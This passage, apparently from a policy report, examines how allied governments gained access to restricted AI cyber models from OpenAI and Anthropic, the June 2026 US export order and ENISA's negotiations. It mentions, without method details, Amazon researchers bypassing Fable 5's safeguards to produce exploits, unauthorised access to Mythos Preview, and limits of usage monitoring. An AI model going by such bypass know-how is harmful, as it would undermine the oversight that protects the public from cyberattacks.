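None of those steps requires a foreign ministry, an embassy or another ally to vouch for the applicant. The steps are also the same for a civilian office that protects hospital networks and an intelligence service that breaks into other people's networks. Some vouching may happen informally. When OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine in September, it announced the offer jointly with a Ukrainian consul general and worked through the country's digital ministry, which looks more like a negotiated agreement than an online application.

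It is also unclear whether OpenAI tells the US government about foreign applicants. Its published process doesn't mention doing so, and no published rule obliges it to report an application or wait for an answer. But Axios reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with government agencies to determine who would have access. Around the end of that month, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company would "take some guidance from the White House about where they want to drive this". That guidance would probably cover allied governments at some point.

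OpenAI's published rules don't fully describe the access states get. The help page reserves Red for approved "business and enterprise organizations". Yet OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, reports that the company has given its cyber models to ENISA and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. NATO's communications agency also has access. Either OpenAI counts state agencies as enterprises, or it makes separate arrangements for them.

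A government can also benefit without applying. In August OpenAI let 16 security and consulting firms, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Capgemini, use Blue or Red in their work for customers. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the access stays with the firm, which agrees the limits of each job with its customer and reviews the findings. The announcement doesn't restrict the customers to particular countries. A ministry that OpenAI had never vetted could therefore hire one of these firms to test its network, but the contractor would see the results.

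OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and approval for that model does not carry over to Red. An agency approved in the spring that never obtained Red approval would then have access only to general models. Agencies that reach OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud were still using the GPT-5.6 generation in late November, when direct customers could apply for GPT-6 Cyber.

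### Broad access or a short list

OpenAI argues that the danger of a cyber model depends on who is using it and for what, as well as on the model. If that is so, a company can release a general model with safeguards to everybody and open up riskier abilities as users give better evidence about themselves. OpenAI wants that evidence to be objective, such as identity documents, and wants to automate the checks over time so that staff make fewer decisions. The company wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

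Baker made the same case in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Gold's CNN report on the opening to governments. She said OpenAI did not believe it should be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools", and that defensive help should not go only to the "Fortune 50". The first remark may mean that published checks should decide access instead of a company's preferences, which would suit an ally that Anthropic had left out. It may also mean that someone else should share the decision, and the only other party Baker mentioned was the White House. An allied government might gain little from that arrangement.

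The case for giving small defenders access is strong. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave the example of local water utilities. A small-town utility would never have met Glasswing's test of code whose failure could be catastrophic for millions. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits. It said in its September announcement that teams had reviewed their code and settings and confirmed fixes while the water kept running. A utility that changes its own settings also doesn't have to wait for a volunteer to write a patch, the delay that held up Glasswing's open-source findings.

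Poland was not among the countries that the Financial Times listed for Glasswing's June expansion, but its computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in software from MikroTik, which makes network routers. CERT Polska's researchers tested the findings on real devices and reported them. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already seen. A small group of approved users with no particular interest in MikroTik might have missed those flaws.

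More searchers also find more flaws in software that others have already searched. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, after Mozilla had searched Firefox with Mythos Preview.

Approval for access doesn't cover the cost of using the models. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, starting with the United States. It said only that it intended to extend the scheme to partner countries in the following weeks.

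Some security researchers think the programme is still too restrictive, according to a TechCrunch report cited in the same article. They say Blue's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. The 2.0% completion rate supports their view on exploit-writing, but most defensive work doesn't need exploits, and a defender who does need them can apply for Red through an employer.

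Identity checks are much less useful for vetting a state than a person. A person who attacks a bank after showing a passport risks arrest, so the check also deters misuse. A national cyber agency's identity is rarely in doubt, and no prosecutor will charge it for spying abroad. The developer instead needs to know what the agency will do with the results and who else in its government will see them.

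The authorised-use rule is supposed to cover this, but it is open to interpretation. The Cyber Abuse Policy bans breaking into systems "without proper authorization". An intelligence service that hacks a foreign ministry usually has authorisation under its own country's law but not from the ministry. OpenAI insists on defensive work and on permission to test a system, which suggests fairly clearly that the ministry's authorisation is required, but an agency could still argue that its own country's is enough.

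Monitoring helps if an agency points the model directly at somebody else's network. It helps much less if the agency has the model write a Linux exploit in its own laboratory and then uses the exploit elsewhere by other means. Writing the exploit is the kind of controlled research that Red exists for, and the logs would look the same whether or not the agency later used it.

OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Cyber to stay within bounds doesn't solve this either, because the user sets the bounds. The training does protect well against the model straying outside them. In one test with no safety instructions, the model left an off-limits service alone in 99.93% of runs, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

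A short list has the same weakness. Anthropic's partners also accepted defensive terms, but the NSA reportedly explored offensive uses of Mythos. A short list does limit the number of organisations that could misuse the model or lose control of it. OpenAI's verification fault in August shows that a system built for thousands of applicants can let in people it should have checked more carefully. A similar mistake in Red would matter far more than that fault, which affected individual Blue accounts, where the model still refused nearly all of the advanced requests.

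OpenAI has moved towards its own short list for its most dangerous model, GPT-6 Cyber. It gave the model first to selected Red customers and promised to extend it to the rest, while Anthropic had by October opened tiers to which security teams can apply. OpenAI's broad verified access now applies to Blue. An allied agency can get GPT-6 Cyber only if OpenAI selects it, and the help pages don't give the selection criteria.

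## The US export order of June 2026

Until June 2026, as most lawyers read the law, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed a licence to let a foreign government use a model hosted on the company's own servers. The White House had objected to Anthropic's plans in April, but nobody reported a legal order. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued one. It withdrew the order after 18 days, but only American organisations could then use Anthropic's newest cyber model while the company discussed with the US government which foreigners could have access.

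### From a voluntary review to a licence

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. Under the review, a developer could ask the government whether a model under development counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA would decide, using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

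An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The 30 days come before the release to partners, not only before a public launch, so an allied agency would have to wait even if the developer already trusted it. The order makes no provision for allies. Its examples of organisations that need help are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

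Trump also included a promise, secured by David Sacks, that nothing in the section on these reviews authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. However, the promise applied only to that section, and a later one preserved all the powers that departments had under existing law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

Ten days later the US government used that power. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed questions about hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was meant for Glasswing partners. At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)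 reported that Anthropic would have to apply for individual licences and would face penalties if it didn't comply.

Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models were unaffected. Those presumably included Mythos Preview, so Canada's cyber agency, for instance, should have kept its access to that model even though it lost the prospect of getting the new one.

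### The legal basis

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
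- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision allows BIS to act through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but none of them had to approve the letter. The State Department, which manages America's alliances, therefore had no formal say in a decision that cut off every ally.

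The order also covered people in the United States because of the foreign national rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person as an export even if both people are in the same US office. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped build.

### Why lawyers called it new

Nobody disputes that Commerce can control some intangible technology. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier AI model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Most objections are about how far the letter stretched those powers.

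One problem is what the order controls. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered the weights of AI models but not the models themselves. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. According to the Mondaq analysis, the letter did not identify any item whose development, production or use required Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

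The government's position is even harder to defend for hosted access, because the weights stay on the server. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The cloud industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked this power.

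The order's geographic reach was also unusual. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person. The government could argue that a Russian officer can open an account from anywhere, but that is a stronger reason to check users more carefully than to cut off a British hospital or the Australian government.

Commerce might have had a better case if it had targeted the model's outputs instead of the model itself. Lawfare argued that some outputs, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack, could count as controlled technology. Users receive outputs, so this approach would avoid the problem with remote access. But an essay for the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter did not mention outputs, and that BIS has said potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. The essay suggests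 that Commerce could instead have put the models on its published control list. The Mayer Brown lawyers also suggest a published control, which would show every developer what level of capability concerned the government.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, which left nothing for a court to overturn, so the legal question probably remains open. The withdrawal does not prevent Commerce from sending a similar letter.

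### Why the government acted

Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the bypass to look for software flaws and produce exploits, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had not paused the release when officials asked it to. Sacks alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the bypass a minor risk and refused to fix it.

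Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and nobody had found a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities.

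Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. The evaluation is not public, so it is hard to judge whether officials knew something that Anthropic didn't. Anthropic had already let the government test the safeguards, but it still received the order days after launch.

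The bypass doesn't fully explain the order, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get around and was supposed to go only to vetted partners. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over access by an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access in their discussions about the bypass and the controls. Concern about diversion to China would fit the order's legal basis better than the bypass does, since the rule Lutnick cited is about foreign military intelligence.

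The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the US government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This reason matters more to allies because it would make even a perfectly trustworthy ally wait.

Some people suspected that the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied it. The timing and the evidence of a bypass make it unlikely that the order was purely revenge, though a company with better relations with the administration might have settled the matter with a phone call. One source told Axios that Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages".

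### The open letter

On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the security startup Corridor, and other security leaders published an open letter asking for the controls to end. They addressed it to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to SC Media. More than 120 people signed it, and they also asked for a new process for assessing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

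The signatories accepted that the models could find flaws and write working exploits. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, their main point was that other models could do this too. If so, the order did little to stop attackers, who could use another model, while defenders lost a tool they had permission to use. The signatories wrote in their letter that the government should not "pull the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason" (Fortune, 2026).

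This argument is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them, because Mythos Preview had been clearly ahead of other models at exploitation. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, the demonstration that alarmed the government does not seem to have depended on that lead. A narrow bypass that lets Fable 5 do what GPT-5.5 does openly is a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone.

The argument that defenders need the best models applies to defenders in allied countries as much as to American ones, but the government's first concession went only to Americans.

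### How the controls ended

The government and Anthropic talked daily for two weeks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder and chief compute officer Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. According to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

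Lutnick had switched from restricting access by nationality to restricting it by organisation. A Canadian engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but one at Canada's own cyber agency could not. This suggests that officials trusted listed employers to supervise their foreign staff. Allied governments seem just as able to supervise their own staff, but none is known to have been on the list.

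Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on 30 June. A licence was "no longer required" for any Mythos or Fable model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company's access rules did not change as much as the law did:

| From | Who needed a licence | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Every foreign person | Nobody | Nobody |
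| 26 June | Foreign persons outside the listed organisations and Anthropic | More than 100 listed US organisations | Nobody |
| 30 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others | The public worldwide, from 1 July |

Anthropic made several concessions in return. It added filters that block Amazon's technique in most cases and send the user to a weaker model, and admitted that the filters would also catch harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security, and information about bypasses and misuse. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to rate how serious a bypass is. According to ITPro, the company wanted strong regulation that would apply the same rules to its competitors.

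The concession that mattered for allies was less formal. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including international ones, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to do this, so it was consulting officials by choice, or at least without a published legal duty. ENISA, for example, got Mythos 5 more than two months after the controls ended.

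### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI did not receive a public order, but it still restricted access to its next model. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the government what the model could do, and at the government's request it released the model first to a small group of partners. The company said it had shared the partners' names with the government. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had gone further and approved them.

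OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" that would lead to a wider release in the following weeks. It hoped the executive order would produce a "repeatable process" for later models. It also said the government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

GPT-5.6 was a general model, not a specialised hacking tool like GPT-5.5-Cyber, so foreign customers who wanted it for coding or office work had to wait along with the cyber agencies. OpenAI's broad verification scheme was little help, because passing an identity check could not get anyone onto a list of partners agreed with Washington. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the government could get much the same result from OpenAI with a request.

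### How allies reacted

Canada had joined Glasswing less than two weeks before the order. Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 14 June that losing the models showed the danger of relying too much on certain ones. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Union had started a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier in June, before the order, and the order gave the programme's supporters their best example yet.

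Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that Chinese models could be an attractive back-up for some purposes, especially those with downloadable weights. But he doubted that this would worry the administration much, because no other country was close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. Allies that object to depending on the United States may not have a realistic alternative for years.

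Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2 July 2026) argued that shared values and security interests were no longer enough to win American trust, and that the White House now also wanted to know how a partner could help the United States win the AI race. Trump told Axios that America was "leading everybody by a lot", and criticised Europe for losing its way as a place for business.

The article described the administration as "blocking allies" two days after Lutnick had withdrawn the controls. The description was legally out of date but still roughly right about Mythos 5. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU hoped to step up its talks with Anthropic and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He added that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls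 so that countries would apply similar standards.

The order was also in tension with Pax Silica, the US-led coalition to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals for AI. The EU and several European governments joined it in late June, when the controls were still in force. The US was therefore asking Europe to help supply the AI industry while denying Europe access to the industry's best models.

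The two policies are consistent from Washington's perspective, because the United States needs other countries for minerals and chipmaking equipment but not to run Mythos 5. Joining the coalition did not visibly speed up anyone's access. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain from such workarounds because it sells an alternative to American models.

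According to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, said in November that the administration should not have withheld the technology from the Five Eyes partners, because the United States relies on those relationships. She wanted closer collaboration, particularly with Australia and Britain.

### What a developer has to do in December 2026

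A US developer does not appear to need a licence to give an ally hosted access to a restricted cyber model, or to have a legal duty to notify the government. Lutnick withdrew the only known order of this kind, and Commerce does not appear to have published a general rule to replace it. However, is-informed letters are private, so a company could have received one without the public knowing. Ordinary export rules still apply, including older controls on hacking tools, and Commerce could more easily treat handing over a model's weights as an export than providing hosted access.

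In practice a developer needs informal clearance for its most capable models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. Following the order is voluntary, but a company that ignores it risks another letter. Even if the company won in court, it could lose weeks of sales first, which is probably enough to make most developers ask for clearance.

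The official path is still mostly secret. By August the White House had finished the voluntary framework and started talks with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. It had not published the framework or said which models it was likely to cover, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Keeping the classified tests secret makes some sense because they could help attackers improve their own systems, but a rule on how an ally can apply doesn't need to be secret.

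An ally has no formal role in the executive order's process, so it still has to persuade the developer to propose it for access and hope that officials don't object. Access to one version of a model may not carry over to the next. Anthropic reportedly did not give Britain's AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before the model's September release, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

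Neither of the autumn's announcements filled this gap. On 29 September Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It concerns how the companies check their own models, and the reported terms do not cover which foreign governments may use them.

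On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He did not say what powers it would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), so its report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. Because an intelligence chief leads it, the task force may well take an interest in foreign access, but it is hard to predict whether it will favour close intelligence partners or tighten the controls on everyone.

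Congress could replace the informal process with a legal one. In September a bipartisan group of senators discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. By late October the proposal had not advanced, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The Remote Access Security Act may matter more for allies. It would give Commerce clear authority over hosted access, which would make the next order harder to challenge, but it could also lead Commerce to publish rules specifying which allies are exempt.

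## The European Union's access through ENISA

The European Union wanted access to Mythos from April 2026 and got it in September. The US export order accounts for only 18 days of that wait. For much of the summer, the European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated with Anthropic over what ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could do with the model and how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems.

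ENISA is an unusual applicant because it mostly advises and coordinates the 27 member states rather than running their networks. A separate team, CERT-EU, responds to attacks on the EU's own institutions, and national agencies such as France's ANSSI defend their own countries. A hospital in Lyon would benefit from ENISA's access only indirectly, through fixes and advice.

### Two offers in May

In April hardly anyone in the EU had access to Mythos Preview. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software and had joined Project Glasswing at the start, believed it was the only member based in the EU. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times by mid-May, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said they had not yet discussed access, according to Cyber Daily. This is a little hard to reconcile with heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which reports that the EU had been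 pressing for access since April. The early meetings may have been mainly about the model's risks.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, and called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice.

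The officials who did attend sounded calmer, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Commission's AI Office, said her office had talked to Anthropic but had not gotten access to its model, and that other models would soon have the same abilities. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and patch their own flaws.

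Around 11 May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new cyber model. He said OpenAI had started contacting member states too, and he wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure. Regnier welcomed the offer mainly because it would help officials monitor how OpenAI deployed the model and address security concerns, so the Commission's interest was at least partly regulatory.

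The EU got access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in July after months of approaches to OpenAI, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. OpenAI took about two months to provide access even though it had volunteered to do so.

In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, a trip that Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had reported in advance. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA after a meeting on 29 May. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that ENISA would join Project Glasswing and be the first EU agency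 to get the model.

Anthropic was probably going to admit several allied bodies around the time it invited ENISA, even without OpenAI's offer. Its June expansion followed the invitation within days, and Washington had promised Japan access in mid-May. OpenAI's offer, which came less than three weeks before the invitation, at most made it awkward to leave ENISA out.

### From invitation to access

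After Anthropic invited ENISA to use Mythos, the EU still had to build a framework that would guarantee secure access on its own side before the agency could use the model. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández, "Our priority now is to continue working with Anthropic" on terms.

Anthropic had good reason to care about secure access, because unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview on the day of its launch. Anyone who takes over an approved user's account can use the model for hacking. The EU would presumably have to control which staff could use the model, from which machines, and where they stored the results. Neither side has published the safeguards they agreed.

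The EU was worried about how much access Anthropic would gain to its systems. The negotiations covered how far that access would extend when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online, which cites a Financial Times report based on people familiar with the talks. ENISA's code and the model's findings would both pass through American companies' servers. If the model works as an agent that tests a running system, it also needs some connection to that system. ENISA could limit the exposure by testing copies in a sealed environment, but it would then miss flaws caused by how an institution has set up its real network.

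Anthropic and the EU also argued for months over the "type and scope" of ENISA's access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The phrase could cover who may use the model, whether ENISA may search live systems or only test the model's abilities, and which software it may examine. Bloomberg doesn't say which of these they disagreed about.

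The export order came during these talks. On 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew it, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

The order can't be the whole explanation. It apparently did not cover Mythos Preview, so ENISA could still have received that model. ENISA also waited another ten weeks for access after the withdrawal. Anthropic was still consulting Washington about foreign partners during those weeks, so the US government may have caused some of the delay. But Canada and Japan had joined Glasswing without any visible dispute over terms, and both are single governments that could decide for themselves. The Commission was negotiating for an agency that did not yet have a suitable testing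 platform.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also withheld from Britain's AISI.

Those are the only terms that a named official has confirmed. Anthropic declined to comment. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use the model only for defence, which matches Glasswing's published rules. The details of the bargaining over secure access, Anthropic's reach into EU systems and the scope of use all come from unnamed people, who described the open questions but not how they were resolved. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither side has disclosed which configuration ENISA received. A Mythos 5 with some of its safeguards switched back on would give quite different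 test results.

OpenAI was much faster this time, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. This was probably because ENISA had been using OpenAI's models since July and had already settled the practical questions. Reaching a first agreement with a developer is slow, but access to later models can be quick if the agreement covers them. Anthropic's agreement evidently did not cover Mythos 5.1.

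### What the AI Act could compel

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. This gave it a form of pressure that Canada and Japan lacked. Regnier had said in May that once it had this power, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed.

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can do this when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating systemic risks. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next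 Web places the power to examine models in Article 55, but that article sets out developers' duties, such as testing their models, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

Article 92 lets the EU inspect a product but doesn't entitle it to use the product, so ENISA could not have relied on the article to search the Commission's own software for flaws. An evaluator might find a few real flaws during an inspection, but a regulator that used this power to get a free security tool would be stretching the law, and Anthropic could challenge the request in court.

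Anthropic might also have argued that the Act did not apply to Mythos 5 because the company had not put it on the European market. The Commission could reasonably have replied that Fable 5, which shares the same underlying model, had been on sale worldwide since 1 July. Sioli had told the Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU.

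The Act is weakest when the US government is the obstacle, because the Commission cannot fine the US Commerce Department. If the export order had still been in force in August, Anthropic would have had to choose between obeying the US government and facing a European fine, or obeying the Commission and facing an American penalty. It would almost certainly have obeyed the US government.

It isn't publicly known whether the August deadline influenced Anthropic, and the Commission hasn't said. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the deadline, which is consistent with Anthropic preferring a deal on defensive terms to a formal demand that could include source code. There were also reasons to doubt that the Commission would soon use its power to make such a demand. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, and the Commission had agreed to cut back parts of the Act to help European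 competitiveness while Washington treated European technology rules as a trade dispute. According to The Next Web, a voluntary arrangement reached after five months sets a very different precedent from a regulator using its powers.

The Commission's other source of pressure on Anthropic was OpenAI's rival offer. By July, that offer allowed the Commission to hold out for better terms from Anthropic, which may have lengthened the talks. But it gave the EU little influence over the two companies together, since both are American and consult the White House. The Commission also said in June that it was stepping up discussions with the United States. No result of those discussions is public, but they may have mattered more than anything the Commission could threaten Anthropic with.

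### The blueprint and the test platform

On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, in which it tried to make the next request easier. The plan has nine main actions, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan*, and the first three concern access:

| Action | Who is responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| An EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including their cyber abilities | The Commission, supporting others | 2027 |
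| A "European Blueprint" for structured access to advanced AI for cybersecurity | The Commission with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing AI with advanced cyber abilities | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service | Last quarter of 2026 |

The blueprint is meant to set the conditions under which public and private organisations in the EU get access to advanced models. The platform will include simulated environments, and the Commission wants to use it to share know-how with operators in energy, finance, health, transport and public administration, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU action plan targets AI misuse*.

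The platform addresses a problem from the summer. If ENISA can offer a developer a ready-made, sealed place to run a model, the two sides no longer have to devise new security arrangements each time. ENISA could also test a model on copies of European software without connecting the model to the originals. The blueprint does less, because it can bind European organisations but not Anthropic, OpenAI or the US government. It would mainly let the EU present one set of terms, so that a power company in Portugal, for example, does not have to negotiate alone.

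Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) fairly describes the plan as mostly recommendations that rely on negotiated access to American models. The Commission acknowledges in the plan, which is on the Council of the EU's website, that other regions develop most of the frontier capabilities. Its immediate advice to organisations was to start using the models they could already get, including open-source ones.

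The AI Office has chosen a consortium to build tools for measuring models' offensive abilities and to assess models on request, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consulting firm Capgemini leads the consortium, which includes the consultancy Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory. The consortium's work should make the Article 92 power to demand access more credible, since the office needs people who can test the models it gets access to. Capgemini is also one of the firms that OpenAI lets use Blue or Red for customers, so the AI Office will need to watch for conflicts of interest when the consortium assesses OpenAI.

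### Relying on an American supplier

Critics, including Clubic, say EU institutions contradict themselves when they often talk about digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology they depend on, while their cybersecurity agency uses an American company's model to secure its own security tools. Clubic also notes that the Trump administration had already blocked foreign access to Mythos once.

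Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, had answered the general argument in June, when he told Clubic that France was building protections such as SecNumCloud, its certification for cloud services, which guards against some risks, including a supplier's "kill switch". He conceded that this does not guarantee access if a government decides to block the technology's export. For that, Europe needs national or European alternatives, though Strubel thought complete self-sufficiency would make no sense.

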